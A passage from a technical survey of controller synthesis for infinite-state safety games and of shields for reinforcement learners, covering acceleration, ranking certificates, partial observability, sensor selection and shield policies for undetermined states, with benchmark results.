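Neither x nor y falls in every round, but x can jump up only when y falls. Since y never rises, x jumps only finitely many times. Between jumps, x keeps falling until the player can lower y again.

The earlier method uses a solver to find the whole argument at once, which can make the constraints too large. The newer one starts with simple lemmas about single quantities and combines them. To allow this, each lemma gets a fourth formula, which describes rounds that lose no progress, even if they make none. In a lemma about y, a round makes progress if y falls and loses none if y does not rise. The combined lemma counts a round as progress if y falls, whatever happens to x, or if x falls while y does not rise. Other combinations cover goals that require two conditions at once, or cases where a helper argument makes the main step possible.

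Heim and Dimitrova added the method to Issy, which already included the earlier form of acceleration. They ran it on 239 games from the literature, allowing 20 minutes and 6 gigabytes of memory per game. Some of the other tools could not accept every game.

| Tool | Games tried | Solved | Solved by no other tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issy, modular acceleration | 239 | 195 | 13 |
| Issy, earlier acceleration | 239 | 191 | 3 |
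| Issy, no acceleration | 239 | 113 | 1 |
| MuVal | 239 | 84 | 4 |
| Syntheos | 180 | 47 | 0 |
| sweap | 206 | 20 | 6 |

The 191 games are those left after 32 timeouts and 16 other failures. Either kind of acceleration adds about 80 games, while the modular version adds only four to the total.

The last two rows, for Syntheos (by Rodríguez and colleagues) and sweap (by Azzopardi and colleagues), are weak evidence against abstraction refinement. Heim and Dimitrova translated games between the tools' formats automatically. Sweap does not accept inputs of unlimited size, so the translation spreads them over several rounds, which can slow sweap down. Sweap also ended without a result on 127 games because of errors or lack of memory, although it solved most games in its developers' own tests.

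Heim and Dimitrova also wrote new games that they expected to need more complicated arguments. On three games of increasing size, the modular version took 4, 26 and 507 seconds, and the earlier version timed out on all of them. On another family of games, the earlier version was faster, taking 11, 24 and 45 seconds against the modular version's 14, 77 and 1,160. The earlier version quickly found a simple argument for these games, while the modular version spent its time on unhelpful combinations.

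When the play must reach a goal again and again, the program may need almost the same argument hundreds of times, each time for a slightly different target. The modular version can store the argument once, with the target left open, and reuse it. On one such game, it finished in 241 seconds with this feature and timed out without it. A safety game has one fixed target, so the feature would probably help less with shield synthesis.

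### Solving the game without blocks

GenSys-LTL, the tool presented in *Towards Efficient Controller Synthesis Techniques for Logical LTL Games*, stores a set of states as a formula and computes each controllable predecessor exactly, without blocks or acceleration. For the tank with real-valued levels, the first step finds the levels at which some action keeps the tank between 0 and 10 for every draw from 0 to 1. Quantifier elimination reduces this condition to "x is below 8 or above 1", where "on" gives the first part and "off" gives the second. Every safe level meets the condition, so the set does not change and the computation stops.

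The tool eliminates quantifiers after every step because solvers slow down badly on the nested formulas that would otherwise build up. When it stops on a safety game, it has computed the exact winning region. If the controller has finitely many kinds of move, it has also computed the maximally permissive strategy. It solved 26 of 27 test games with a 15-minute limit.

The paper also gives a game on which the tool never stops. A number x starts at 0 or more, and the controller can raise or lower it by 1 and must get it below 0. The tool finds x ≤ 1, then x ≤ 2, then x ≤ 3, and never covers all the starting values. This is the infinite slide again, except that the controller now wants to reach the bottom. The paper acknowledges that acceleration can finish on this game, but claims that acceleration does not attempt to compute the exact winning region. The proof in *Solving Infinite-State Games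 via Acceleration (Full Version)* contradicts this, at least for the published version of the method.

### Guessing a proof of a fixed shape

The Cinderella–Stepmother game is a standard test for these tools. Five buckets stand in a circle. In each round the stepmother pours in 1 litre of water, divided as she likes, and Cinderella then empties two neighbouring buckets. Cinderella is the controller, and she loses if any bucket overflows.

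The stepmother wins whenever the capacity is below 2 litres. Each round, she pours her litre so that two non-adjacent buckets are equally full, and Cinderella can empty only one of them. The other holds 1/2 litre after the first round, then 3/4, then 7/8, approaching 1. Once it holds more than the capacity minus 1, the next litre makes it overflow. Reaching that level takes four rounds if the capacity is 1.9, and 34 if it is 2 − 10⁻¹⁰. If the capacity is 2 − ε for an unknown ε, no fixed number of rounds is enough for every ε, so plain iteration never ends.

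*Automated Approach for Solving Infinite-state Polynomial Reachability Games* avoids counting rounds. It looks for a ranking certificate, a function f that assigns a number to each state and meets three conditions:

- f is at least 0 at the start.
- Wherever f is at least 0 on the controller's turn, every move lowers f by at least 1 and keeps it at 0 or more.
- Wherever f is at least 0 on the environment's turn, some move does the same.

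The last two conditions apply only until the play reaches an unsafe state. The environment wins from every state where f is at least 0, because f cannot keep falling by 1 without dropping below 0.

The program writes f and the environment's strategy as polynomials with unknown coefficients, up to a degree the user chooses. It uses theorems from algebra to turn the conditions on all states into conditions on the coefficients alone, and a solver looks for values that satisfy them. On the classic game this took 0.4 seconds for a capacity of 2 − 10⁻¹⁰ and 0.9 seconds with ε left unknown, a case no automatic method had solved before. Rpgsolve and GenSys, the predecessor of GenSys-LTL, both timed out after five minutes at 2 − 10⁻¹⁰. But the GenSys-LTL paper reports 42 seconds for a capacity even closer to 2, so the comparison may depend on how each team encoded the game.

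The method is certain to find a certificate only if all variables stay within a closed, bounded range, a polynomial certificate and a polynomial strategy exist, and the degree is high enough. The necessary degree isn't known in advance, so a failed search doesn't rule out a certificate. In a variant where a quadratic constraint limits the stepmother's pours, the program solved every instance with a fixed capacity but timed out when ε was unknown.

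Some games have no certificate. Suppose the controller first picks any level on the infinite slide and then has to ride down. It loses whichever level it picks, but f at the first state would have to be larger than every level it could pick, which is impossible. The paper proves that a certificate always exists if the controller has only finitely many choices in each state. This covers a learner that chooses from a list of actions, but not necessarily one whose outputs are numbers.

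A ranking certificate can prove that no shield can protect a given starting state. It cannot show which actions a shield may permit, because states where f is negative may be winning or losing. Proving that the controller wins requires a set Y of safe states that lies inside CPre(Y), so that the controller can always keep the play in Y. On the slide that extends to the negative numbers, the states with level below 0 form such a set. Finding one can be hard, but checking it takes a single computation of controllable predecessors, so a designer can guess a set and safely use it if it passes the check.

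## Refinement when the controller cannot see the whole state

Every method so far assumes that the controller sees the exact state before it acts. Real controllers see only what their sensors show. A tank may have a float switch instead of a gauge, and a robot may not see an obstacle in the next room. Such a controller must choose the same action in any two situations it cannot tell apart.

### What the controller knows

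An observation is what the sensors show in a given state. A knowledge set contains every state the play could be in, given the controller's observations and actions so far. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2007), in *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information*, give the rule for updating it. If the controller's knowledge set is K, and it plays action a and then observes o, its new knowledge set is

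K′ = Post(a, K) ∩ S(o),

where Post(a, K) contains every state that a can lead to from K, and S(o) contains the states with observation o.

Suppose the water tank starts at level 5 and the controller knows this. Without a sensor, the knowledge set gains one level each round, because each draw may be 0 or 1. After nine rounds it contains ten levels, which cannot all lie between 1 and 9, so the controller loses. The controller can guarantee safety for at most eight rounds, for example by choosing "on" twice and then "off" six times. By then every level from 1 to 9 is possible, and either action could take the tank out of the safe range.

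A one-bit sensor that shows whether the level is at least 5 is enough to win, because the shield with blocks 1 to 4 and 5 to 9 needed only this bit. The controller chooses "off" if the level is at least 5 and "on" otherwise.

A sensor that shows only whether the level is odd or even is also enough, but the controller then needs memory, unlike a controller that sees the whole state. From a known level, each action leads to one of two neighbouring levels, one odd and one even, so the reading identifies the new level. Without memory, the controller can only choose one action for all odd levels and one for all even levels, and the environment can defeat every such rule.

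Limited sensors can also leave both players without a strategy that is sure to win. In the tank without sensors, every fixed sequence of actions loses to some sequence of draws. If the environment commits to a rule for its draws, some sequence of actions keeps the tank safe under that rule, but the controller doesn't know which one. Chatterjee and colleagues describe a similar game in which the controller has to reach a target. No fixed strategy is sure to reach it, but choosing actions at random reaches it with probability 1. Randomness does not help with safety objectives, because a controller that can be safe with probability 1 can also be safe for certain.

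### A game over knowledge sets

The standard way to solve such a game is to play it on the knowledge sets. The controller picks an action, the environment picks the next observation, and the update rule gives the next knowledge set. A set is unsafe if it contains an unsafe state. The controller always knows its knowledge set, so this is an ordinary safety game, and the controller wins it exactly when it can win the original game with its sensors. The environment has an advantage here because it has to choose only an observation, not a hidden state.

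The disadvantage of this method is that a game with n states can have up to 2ⁿ − 1 nonempty knowledge sets, which is 511 for the nine safe levels of the tank. The sensor for "at least 5" reduces this to 46, because all levels in a set must share a reading. Chatterjee and colleagues show that these games can be solved in exponential time. For games in which the controller has to reach a target, exponential time is also necessary in the worst case.

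Their algorithm stores only the largest winning knowledge sets, because a strategy that wins from a knowledge set also wins from each of its subsets. For the tank with the sensor, these are {1, …, 4} and {5, …, 9}, which together represent all 46 winning sets.

### Splitting blocks without informing the controller

In the earlier refinement loops, the controller's strategy depends on the current block. If the sensors cannot distinguish two blocks, the real controller cannot follow that strategy. For example, the loop of Henzinger and colleagues wins the tank game with the blocks {1}, {2, …, 7} and {8, 9}, but a controller without a sensor cannot determine which block the tank is in.

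The model therefore has to become more exact without giving the controller more information. In 2008, Dimitrova and Finkbeiner presented the first counterexample-guided loop that does this. They merge states into blocks and then build knowledge sets from the blocks, because building all the concrete knowledge sets first is infeasible for realistic systems.

A predicate is observable if it mentions only variables that the controller can see. Their simplified game works as follows:

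- A position is a set of blocks that give the same answers to all observable predicates.
- Moves follow the usual rule, which weakens the controller and strengthens the environment, applied to all the blocks in the set together.
- The next position contains every block that the play may have reached and that fits the new observation.
- A position is unsafe if any of its blocks contains an unsafe state.

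If the controller wins this game, it also wins the real one, using only what it can observe.

For the tank without a sensor, splitting the hidden states into finer blocks makes the verdict more exact, but the controller still loses. With the three blocks above and a start at level 5, it can survive only three rounds. For example, after "off", "on" and "off", all three blocks are possible, and the next action may be fatal. With nine single-level blocks, it survives eight rounds.

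The choice of predicates also affects how much the controller knows in the simplified game. Suppose the controller can see an alarm mark on the tank but not the level. The predicate "the level is above the mark" mixes a hidden variable with an observable one. The simplified game has to treat the whole predicate as hidden, so the controller loses the information that the mark gives it. Dimitrova and Finkbeiner therefore avoid mixed predicates.

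A predicate can be necessary even if it seems irrelevant to winning. In one example, the controller has to output the value of a hidden bit. It can see a number that keeps its sign if the bit is 0 and changes sign repeatedly if the bit is 1. The controller can win whatever the number is, but only if the simplified game records whether the number is positive, because the controller learns the bit by comparing signs over time.

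### Testing a counterstrategy

The counterstrategy is again a finite tree. For a controller that sees the whole state, the test checks for one concrete state in which every action fails. A controller with limited sensors can also lose if each action fails in a different state, as long as it cannot tell these states apart.

Suppose the environment starts by filling the tank to any level from 1 to 9, and then threatens an overflow after "on" and a dry tank after "off". The earlier test, in which both branches shared one level x, found this threat spurious. For a controller without a sensor, each branch has its own copy of the level:

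1 ≤ x ≤ 9,  x + 2 − d₁ ≥ 10,
1 ≤ x′ ≤ 9,  x′ − d₂ ≤ 0,  with d₁ and d₂ each 0 or 1.

These constraints have a solution, such as x = 9 and x′ = 1 with a draw of 1 in both branches, so the counterstrategy is genuine.

With the sensor for "at least 5", both branches must also agree on the reading s. The first branch needs a level of 8 or 9, which makes s true, but the second needs level 1, which makes s false. This contradiction shows that the counterstrategy is spurious.

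Dimitrova and Finkbeiner's formula generalizes this example. It has one part for each sequence of actions in the tree. Different parts share a copy of the observable variables until their actions differ, but each part always has its own copy of the hidden variables. Dimitrova and Finkbeiner prove that the formula has a solution exactly when the counterstrategy is genuine.

### Two reasons for a false counterstrategy

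If the formula has no solution, the program looks for the reason and refines the game accordingly.

**Inexact moves.** For some sequence of actions, no real play leads to a violation. The counterexample is spurious because of the blocks, so the program works backwards through the tree, much as Focus does, and collects predicates that distinguish states where the environment can really succeed from those where it cannot. These predicates may concern hidden variables.

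**Inexact observations.** Each sequence of actions has a real losing play, but the controller can tell some of these plays apart. The simplified controller therefore has less information than the real one, and the program has to add observable predicates. It finds them by interpolating between parts of the formula that contradict each other. These parts share only observable variables, so the interpolant contains only observable variables. In the tank example, the interpolant is "s is true".

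An ordinary interpolant might compare readings from different moments, as in "the second reading is higher than the first". This is not a condition on a single state, so it cannot define blocks. Dimitrova and Finkbeiner adapted an interpolation algorithm for linear inequalities so that each inequality concerns only one moment. In the example with the hidden bit, this gives separate conditions on the sign at each moment.

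After each refinement, the environment can no longer use the same counterstrategy or a more exact version of it. As in other loops that use interpolation, this alone does not guarantee that the loop stops. Dimitrova and Finkbeiner therefore allow only interpolants that compare single observable variables with whole numbers up to a limit, and raise the limit only when no such interpolant exists.

The 2008 paper proves that the loop then stops if the game has a suitable finite region algebra that also meets a condition on observations. By the time the controller can tell two losing plays apart, some observable region must separate them. Timed games and bounded rectangular systems qualify if they meet this condition. The paper reports no experiments.

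Some games with infinitely many states do not need a refinement loop. *Lossy Channel Games under Incomplete Information* (Dimitrova and Finkbeiner, 2013) studies games in which the controller is one process in a communication protocol. The controller exchanges messages with another process through queues of unlimited length that may lose messages, and it sees only its own state and the first message in some queues. Safety games of this kind are decidable because message loss gives the possible queue contents an ordering that forces the computation to stop.

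### Which sensors are enough

When the controller loses, a designer may want to know whether a better sensor would help. *Abstractions and sensor design in partial-information, reactive controller synthesis* uses the refinement loop to answer this. Its sensor model specifies when the controller can see each variable. For example, a robot may see an obstacle only when the obstacle is within two units in each direction.

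If the loop finds a genuine counterstrategy, the program runs the loop again as if the controller could see the whole state. If the controller still loses, no sensor can help. If it wins, limited sensing was the problem, and measuring the predicates from the second run is enough to fix it, because the winning strategy depends only on the current block and the predicates' values identify that block.

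The list may be longer than necessary. For the tank, the loop with full sight produces a list with sensors for "at most 1" and "at least 8", but either one alone is enough. With the first, the controller runs the pump only at level 1. With the second, it runs the pump except at levels 8 and 9.

The paper's experiments involve a robot in two connected rooms with two moving obstacles. The robot moves exactly 2 units sideways, but 1 to 1.5 units up or down. It must not hit anything or return to the first room after entering the second.

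In the first case, the sensor for the vertical position works only every other round. The loop found a winning strategy in 17 iterations and 5.8 minutes, with 45 predicates and 2,516 abstract states. The constants in the predicates had at most one decimal place, so the paper concludes that a sensor with that precision is enough. In the second case, the robot also cannot see the obstacle in the other room. The loop took 21 iterations and about 30 minutes, with 60 predicates and 8,855 abstract states. The robot won both times with the sensors it had, so neither case tested the step that proposes new ones.

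### The cheapest set of sensors

A designer often has to choose among sensors with known prices. *Controllers with Minimal Observation Power (Application to Timed Systems)* (Bulychev, Cassez and colleagues, 2012) shows how to find the cheapest set that lets the controller win a timed safety game. In this game, the controller may change its action only when its observation changes.

The program picks a set of sensors and solves the game with it. If the controller wins, the program discards every set that costs at least as much. If the controller loses, the program discards every subset of that set, because fewer sensors cannot help. It repeats this until no sets are left.

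Suppose the tank starts at level 5, the controller has a memory, and three sensors are available:

| Sensor shows whether the level is | Cost |
|---|---|
| at least 5 | 4 |
| odd | 2 |
| at least 9 | 1 |

There are eight possible sets of sensors. The program might first try "at least 5" alone. The controller wins, so every set that costs 4 or more drops out. Next it tries "at least 9" alone. The controller loses, because each "on" raises the highest possible level until it reaches 8, and then the controller can only choose "off" until the tank may be dry. This also rules out having no sensor. The program then tries "odd" alone, and the controller wins at a cost of 2. This eliminates the remaining set, so the program has solved three games instead of eight.

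The catalogue has to be finite. Bulychev and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether some finite selection from the catalogue is enough if it contains "clock x is below 1/q" for every clock x and every whole number q ≥ 1.

### Finding the moments to act

Dimitrova and Finkbeiner (2012), in *Counterexample-guided Synthesis of Observation Predicates*, search for observations without a catalogue to choose from. In their example, a conveyor belt carries one of two types of box, and the controller has to push the box off with the piston for its type. The controller can detect when the box passes a sensor, but it cannot see the type. Its own clock, y, starts when the belt does.

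A type 1 box passes the sensor after 4 to 6 seconds, and a type 2 box after 7 to 8 seconds. Either box reaches its piston after 9 to 10 seconds and stays there until at least second 11. The controller needs two predicates on the clock y. It uses "y is at least 7" to determine which type has passed, and "y equals 10.5" to decide when to push. No whole number of seconds works for the push, because the box may not have arrived at second 10 and may be leaving at second 11.

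The first predicate is a decision predicate, which helps the controller choose an action. The second is an action point, a moment at which it can act. Before this work, the only known way to find such predicates was to try successively finer time units, such as whole seconds, then half seconds, then quarter seconds.

The loop starts without action points. If the controller wants to act later, the environment decides exactly when the action happens, but no later than the next action point. This weakens the controller, so a win still carries over to the real game. It also leaves the controller with finitely many choices, so the 2008 method applies. When the environment wins, there are three possibilities:

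1. The counterstrategy fails even with the current action points. The program adds decision predicates with the 2008 method.
2. The counterstrategy works with the current action points but fails if the controller can choose its own moments. The program computes moments that defeat the counterstrategy and makes them action points. It first looks for a solution with one such moment for each of the controller's choices, then with two, and so on.
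3. The counterstrategy works whatever moments the controller chooses. The controller cannot win.

The search in the second case may never end, since no algorithm can solve all timed games with limited observation.

Dimitrova and Finkbeiner tested a prototype on two published examples, a system that paints boxes and one that sorts bricks. To make the required timing finer relative to the length of the process, they added a large number to every positive constant. They compared the prototype with Uppaal-Tiga, a timed-game solver, which they gave suitable observations in advance. The table gives running times in seconds, with a limit of 1,800.

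| Added to each constant | Boxes, prototype | Boxes, Uppaal-Tiga | Bricks, prototype | Bricks, Uppaal-Tiga |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.50 | 0.08 | 24.85 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 29.65 | 3.57 | 25.16 | 2.63 |
| 1,000 | 29.53 | 336.34 | 25.29 | 302.08 |
| 10,000 | 54.85 | timeout | 25.83 | timeout |
| 100,000 | 52.88 | timeout | 25.40 | timeout |

The prototype needed two action points for the boxes and three for the bricks, regardless of the constants. Uppaal-Tiga was far faster on the original examples, but it slowed down as the constants grew, even though its task was easier. The result applies to systems that need few action points, and two examples are too few to show how common such systems are.

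### Shields for partially observed systems

A shield for a controller with limited sensors has to track the knowledge set while the system runs. It permits an action only if every observation that could follow leads to a winning knowledge set.

With the sensor for "at least 5", a shield that looks only at the current reading can permit only one action for each reading. A shield that tracks which levels are possible can sometimes permit more. When the reading changes from "at least 5" to "below 5", the level must be exactly 4. The controller can then safely choose "off" three more times, after which the level could be 1 and the shield must permit only "on".

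Refinement also helps such a shield. If the shield tracks only the blocks 1 to 4 and 5 to 9, it cannot use the fact that the level is exactly 4, so it forbids "off" immediately. Splitting the lower block into single levels allows those three actions again, with the same sensor.

In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) build shields for learners in systems with random outcomes and limited observations. Their belief supports are knowledge sets, with chance in the role of the environment. Building the shield requires knowing which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are. The main obstacle is again the exponential number of sets.

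Their solution is to divide the system into smaller models and compute a shield for each. For example, they divide a grid with several dead zones into four quadrants. Each quadrant's model also includes the states just across its border, so that its shield can check whether it is safe to leave the quadrant. They report shields for environments two orders of magnitude larger than other model-based methods could handle.

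This approach reduces the number of sets by dividing the system, not by merging states and refining the result. The refinement loops described above could in principle build shields too, if the program kept refining after finding that the controller can win.

Even with a perfect model, the shield forbids some harmless actions. At level 7 the controller could safely turn the pump on, but the shield must forbid this as long as level 8 is also possible. Only a better sensor or further readings can rule out level 8.

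## What a shield should do in undetermined states

Refinement can take hours, and on an infinite game it may never end. A designer who needs a shield sooner has a model in which some blocks are proved winning, some are proved losing and the rest are undetermined. The exact shield, as *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* puts it, disables an action exactly when allowing it would make it impossible to guarantee safety. An unfinished model does not settle this question for every action, so the designer has to choose a policy for the open cases:

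- **Block.** Permit an action only if every possible next state is proved winning.
- **Allow.** Permit an action unless some possible next state is proved losing.
- **Hand over.** Let a trusted backup controller take over before the play leaves the states that it can keep safe.
- **Compute.** Refine the model or search ahead from the current state while the system runs.

The slide shows how the first two differ. Positions 0 to 3 are winning, 4 to 6 are too steep to stop on, and 7 is the drop. If the program starts with the blocks {0, 1}, {2, …, 6} and {7}, the first pass proves 0 and 1 winning because the controller can stay there. It leaves 2 to 6 undetermined, and the program then splits off 6, 5 and 4 in turn.

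| Splits done | Proved winning | Undetermined | Safe pairs that "block" permits | "Allow" permits the step from 3 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1 | 2 to 6 | 3 of 7 | yes |
| 1 | 0, 1 | 2 to 5 | 3 of 7 | yes |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 2 to 4 | 3 of 7 | yes |
| 3 | 0 to 3 | none | 7 of 7 | no |

The blocking shield confines the learner to positions 0 and 1 until the third split. The allowing shield lets it move to 2 and 3, which is harmless, and then to 4, from which no shield can keep it safe. The allowing shield still permits the step to 4 after the second split, even though both actions from 4 lead to a position already proved losing. After the third split, the two shields are identical.

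### What blocking guarantees

Let F be the set of safe states and M the set of concrete states in must-winning blocks. The proof requires only that M be contained in both F and CPre(M), the set of states from which the controller can force the play into M in one round.

1. Suppose the play is at a state in M. By the second fact, some action leads into M whatever the environment replies. The shield permits this action, so the learner always has at least one choice.
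2. Every action that the shield permits leads into M, by the shield's own rule. The next state is therefore in M again, and step 1 applies to it.
3. By induction the play never leaves M, and by the first fact it never leaves the safe states.

The proof holds even if M is only part of the winning region. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) similarly states that any winning strategy gives a correct shield, whether the shield is placed before or after the learner. An unfinished refinement leaves the learner less freedom but does not weaken the guarantee.

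The guarantee does not cover a play that starts outside M. If the learner starts at position 2 of the slide, "stay" leads to 2 and "advance" leads to 3. Neither position is in M before the third split, so the shield permits no action, although 2 is a winning position. The same happens if the real environment pushes the play out of M by doing something the model excludes. If M is empty, as it was when the slide began with a single block for positions 0 to 6, a blocking shield permits no action anywhere.

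A blocking shield therefore needs a second rule for states outside M. One option is to prefer an action that is certain to lead into M, if one exists, and otherwise to permit any action not proved losing. The proof applies from the moment the play enters M.

### Replacing the shield while the system runs

Refinement can continue in the background while an early shield is in use. When a better model is ready, the new shield can take over between any two rounds. The current state lies in the old M, and refinement can only add states to M as long as each new block is part of an old one. The current state therefore also lies in the new M, and the proof applies again from there. On the slide, a learner waiting at position 1 can move on after the third split.

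A shield that stores a list of actions for each block must replace the blocks and the lists together, or it might apply a list computed for a different set of states.

If the new model's cells do not subdivide the old ones, as when a 30 by 30 grid replaces a 20 by 20 grid, the new region M₂ may not contain the current state. The designer can use the union of M₂ and the old region M₁ instead. The controller can force the play from any state in M₁ back into M₁, and from any state in M₂ back into M₂, so it can keep the play in the union. The union therefore satisfies both conditions of the proof. A designer can also run several refinements of the same game in parallel and combine the regions they prove safe.

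All of this assumes the game's rules stay the same. A shield built from a changed model, such as one learned from experience, may correctly reject a state that the old shield accepted.

### What allowing guarantees

The allowing shield, by contrast, never blocks a safe action, because each action it blocks can lead to a state from which the environment can force a violation. It does not guarantee safety, and it may reach a state where it blocks every action, as it does at position 6 of the slide.

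Small risks add up under this policy. If each undetermined step independently has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a lost state, a learner that takes a hundred such steps has about a 63 per cent chance of reaching one. Allowing undetermined steps therefore suits settings where a violation does little harm, such as training in a simulator that can restart after a crash. It can also suit a human operator who wants the shield to block only actions known to be mistakes.

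### Handing over to a backup controller

A backup controller is a fixed strategy together with a set R of states from which it is proven to keep the play safe forever. The learner acts freely as long as its next state is sure to lie in R. Otherwise the backup acts. Control engineers call this a simplex architecture.

The proof for blocking also covers this case, with R in place of M. R comes from checking a fixed strategy, which is easier than solving a game because the controller has no choices left. On the slide, the backup "always stay" gives R = {0, 1, 2, 3} at once, whereas refinement needed three splits. This works only because the designer already had a good strategy in mind. If the backup does not cover the whole winning region, R is smaller than the region a finished refinement would find.

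Model predictive shielding extends the idea by checking before each action whether the backup could still bring the system into its proved region within the next k steps (Könighofer, Rudolf et al., *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). If not, the backup takes over.

In the water tank, suppose the backup chooses "on" below level 5 and "off" otherwise, and the designer has proved it safe only for levels 4 to 6. At level 4 the learner may choose "off", because the tank can then fall at most to 3, and the backup would bring it back in one round. At level 6 the learner may not choose "on", because the tank could rise to 8 and the environment could keep it there by never drawing water. The backup would be safe at 8, but it could not guarantee a return to the proved region.

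Könighofer and colleagues argue that an ordinary shield interferes less than either arrangement because it lets the learner choose any safe action instead of imposing one. That holds when the shield is exact. If the refinement is unfinished, a backup with a large region may well leave the learner more freedom than the shield does, and the designer can combine the two by using the union of M and R.

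*It's Time to Play Safe* (Bloem, Jensen and colleagues, 2020) synthesizes the safe replacement and the switching rule together for systems with clocks, where waiting can itself be unsafe. The shield normally copies the system's outputs and takes control after a wrong one. It may also act when any further delay would leave the winning region, because it cannot predict whether the system would act in time. For the boiler that jams after 6 seconds without venting, that moment is second 6. A shield that only vetoes actions would do nothing then, and the boiler would burst.

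### Refining or searching at run time

A program that computes at run time can focus on the few undetermined states that the play is about to reach. At position 1 of the slide, the learner proposes "advance", which leads to 2. One check shows that the controller can stay at 2, so the set {0, 1, 2} satisfies the two conditions of the proof and the shield can permit the step. The border rule needed three splits to reach the same verdict because it works backwards from the drop, one losing position at a time.

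A fixed-depth search can leave lines of play unfinished. If it counts a line as safe only once the line has entered M or another set that passes the check, the shield keeps the guarantee of the blocking policy. If it counts a line as safe whenever it has found no violation so far, the shield has the same weakness as the allowing policy. From position 3, "advance" leads to 4, 5, 6 and then 7, so a search three rounds deep finds no violation. With a hundred steep positions, even a search a hundred rounds deep would miss the drop.

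Könighofer and colleagues use the second kind of search in systems where the other agents move at random with known probabilities. Their example is a service robot in a building with corridors, which has to make a decision only at corners and crossings. As soon as it leaves one crossing, the program starts to analyse the options at the next:

1. It builds a small model of everything that could happen from now until a fixed number of steps after the next decision, including all the movements of the other agents.
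2. For each option it computes the smallest achievable probability of a violation within that period.
3. It blocks an option if its probability, multiplied by a factor δ between 0 and 1, exceeds the probability of the safest option.
4. If another agent commits itself to a route in the meantime, the program can repeat the analysis with less uncertainty.

With δ = 0.5, the shield permits options up to twice as risky as the safest one. The limit is therefore 2 per cent when the safest option has a risk of 1 per cent, and 80 per cent when it has a risk of 40 per cent. The rule always permits at least one option, so the learner can always act, but all the permitted options may be bad.

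The method's computing time has no upper limit, so Könighofer and colleagues restrict it to settings where the agent can wait if the analysis is late. They also expect it to fail where every state requires a decision, because there is then almost no time between decisions and the small models become too large. They recommend looking further ahead than the distance between two neighbouring decision points.

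They tested the approach on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Shielded agents performed better during learning in every experiment. In most experiments, however, their final policies were less safe than those of agents trained without a shield, even when the shield gave a negative reward for each blocked action.

*Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) mentions a method closer to the refinement described in earlier sections. It refines the abstraction while the system runs, re-estimates the probabilities, and periodically synthesizes a new shield from the updated model.

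### Switching the shield off where the learner is proved safe

Run-time checks take time even when they find nothing to correct. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) reduce this overhead by analysing the learner, a trained neural network, and running the shield only on inputs where they have not proved the network safe.

More than 250 agents were trained on each of two navigation tasks. The five best agents in the simpler task had no collisions in 100 random trials, but a verification program found inputs on which each of them would collide. A shield would have prevented these collisions. It changed fewer than 9 per cent of the agents' actions on average, but it slowed the agents down by a factor of 31 to 40.

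Their method sorts the inputs in several stages:

- A sampling program divides the inputs into regions and labels a region as safe if it finds no violation there.
- A verifier then tries to prove each of these labels and relabels the region as unsafe if it finds a violation.
- The remaining unsafe regions, about 60,000 in the simpler task, are too many to check quickly at run time. A clustering program merges them into fewer, larger ones, which may include some safe inputs.

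The undetermined inputs are thus treated as unsafe, as in the blocking policy. This does much less harm here, because treating a safe input as unsafe only makes the shield run unnecessarily and doesn't take any actions away from the learner.

In the simpler task, the shield was active for 29 to 45 per cent of the steps, and the slowdown fell to a factor of 13 to 22. Offline verification took about two hours per agent. In the second task, with a simulated robot, the slowdown factor fell from 4.4–4.8 to 1.5–3.6. Corsi and colleagues skipped the formal verification there, so those results have only a probabilistic guarantee.

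For games that require looking ahead, the verifier has to prove that the network's action keeps the play in M. On the slide, a network that advances from 3 to 4 reaches a position that is not itself unsafe. A verifier that checked only the next position would approve the step, and the shield would be off when the learner needed it.

### When success depends on cooperation

Outside M, the controller may have no strategy that is known to work against every environment. It can still prefer actions that succeed if the environment cooperates. *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea instead to how soon a shield can give control back. Its shields enforce safety whether or not the environment cooperates.

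One example is a drone whose operator sends it from waypoint to waypoint. One rule requires it to leave a restricted zone within two steps. If the operator orders it to stay in the zone, the shield sends it elsewhere. The planning software continues as if the drone had obeyed, so its next command may be impossible from the drone's actual position, and the shield has to intervene again. A hostile sequence of commands could keep this going forever. An earlier type of shield, which must return control within a fixed number of steps, therefore does not exist for this drone.

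A strategy is admissible if no other strategy does at least as well against every behaviour of the opponent and better against some. Humphrey and colleagues compute an admissible strategy in two stages. In states where the shield can guarantee to end its intervention, it does so as fast as possible. In other states, it chooses a correction that could end the intervention soonest if the operator's commands allow it, for example if the operator tells the drone to wait where it is.

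The same principle gives a sensible fallback for undetermined states. If one action leads into M for some of the environment's replies and another leads there for none, the first is usually the better choice, but it does not guarantee safety.

### When no shield exists

An undetermined starting state may also be losing, and then no refinement will produce a shield for it. While refinement runs, a designer can also search for proof that the state is losing. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* describes a search for short ways the environment can cause a safety violation.

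The simplest kind is a fixed sequence of environment moves that works whatever the controller does. In the paper's example, the environment picks a whole number x in each round and the controller answers with a whole number y. If x is below 2, y must be above 1 in the next round. If x is at least 2, y must be below x in the same round. If the environment plays 1 and then 2, the second y must be above 1 and below 2, which is impossible for a whole number.

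To find such a sequence, the program makes k copies of the rules, one per round, and uses a solver to check whether some environment moves lead to a broken rule whatever moves the controller chooses. In the example, no such moves exist for k = 1, and for k = 2 the solver returns the moves 1 and 2. Another version first translates the rules into yes-or-no variables, which guarantees that the check for each k finishes.

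Sometimes the environment can win only by reacting to the controller. If it wins by repeating the controller's last number, for example, no fixed sequence of moves is enough, because the controller could always pick a different number. The paper therefore also searches for conditional strategies, in which the environment observes part of the play before it continues.

Any winning strategy that the program finds for the environment is real, so the designer can stop refining and change the rules. If the search fails, the designer can conclude at most that the environment cannot win within k rounds, and not even that if the search covered only fixed sequences of moves.

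### Risk budgets are a different problem

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes "optimistic" and "pessimistic" shields, which are meant to keep the probability of ever reaching a bad state below a limit. They assume that the model, including all its probabilities, is known exactly. They do not deal with missing verdicts, so their names do not refer to the allowing and blocking policies.

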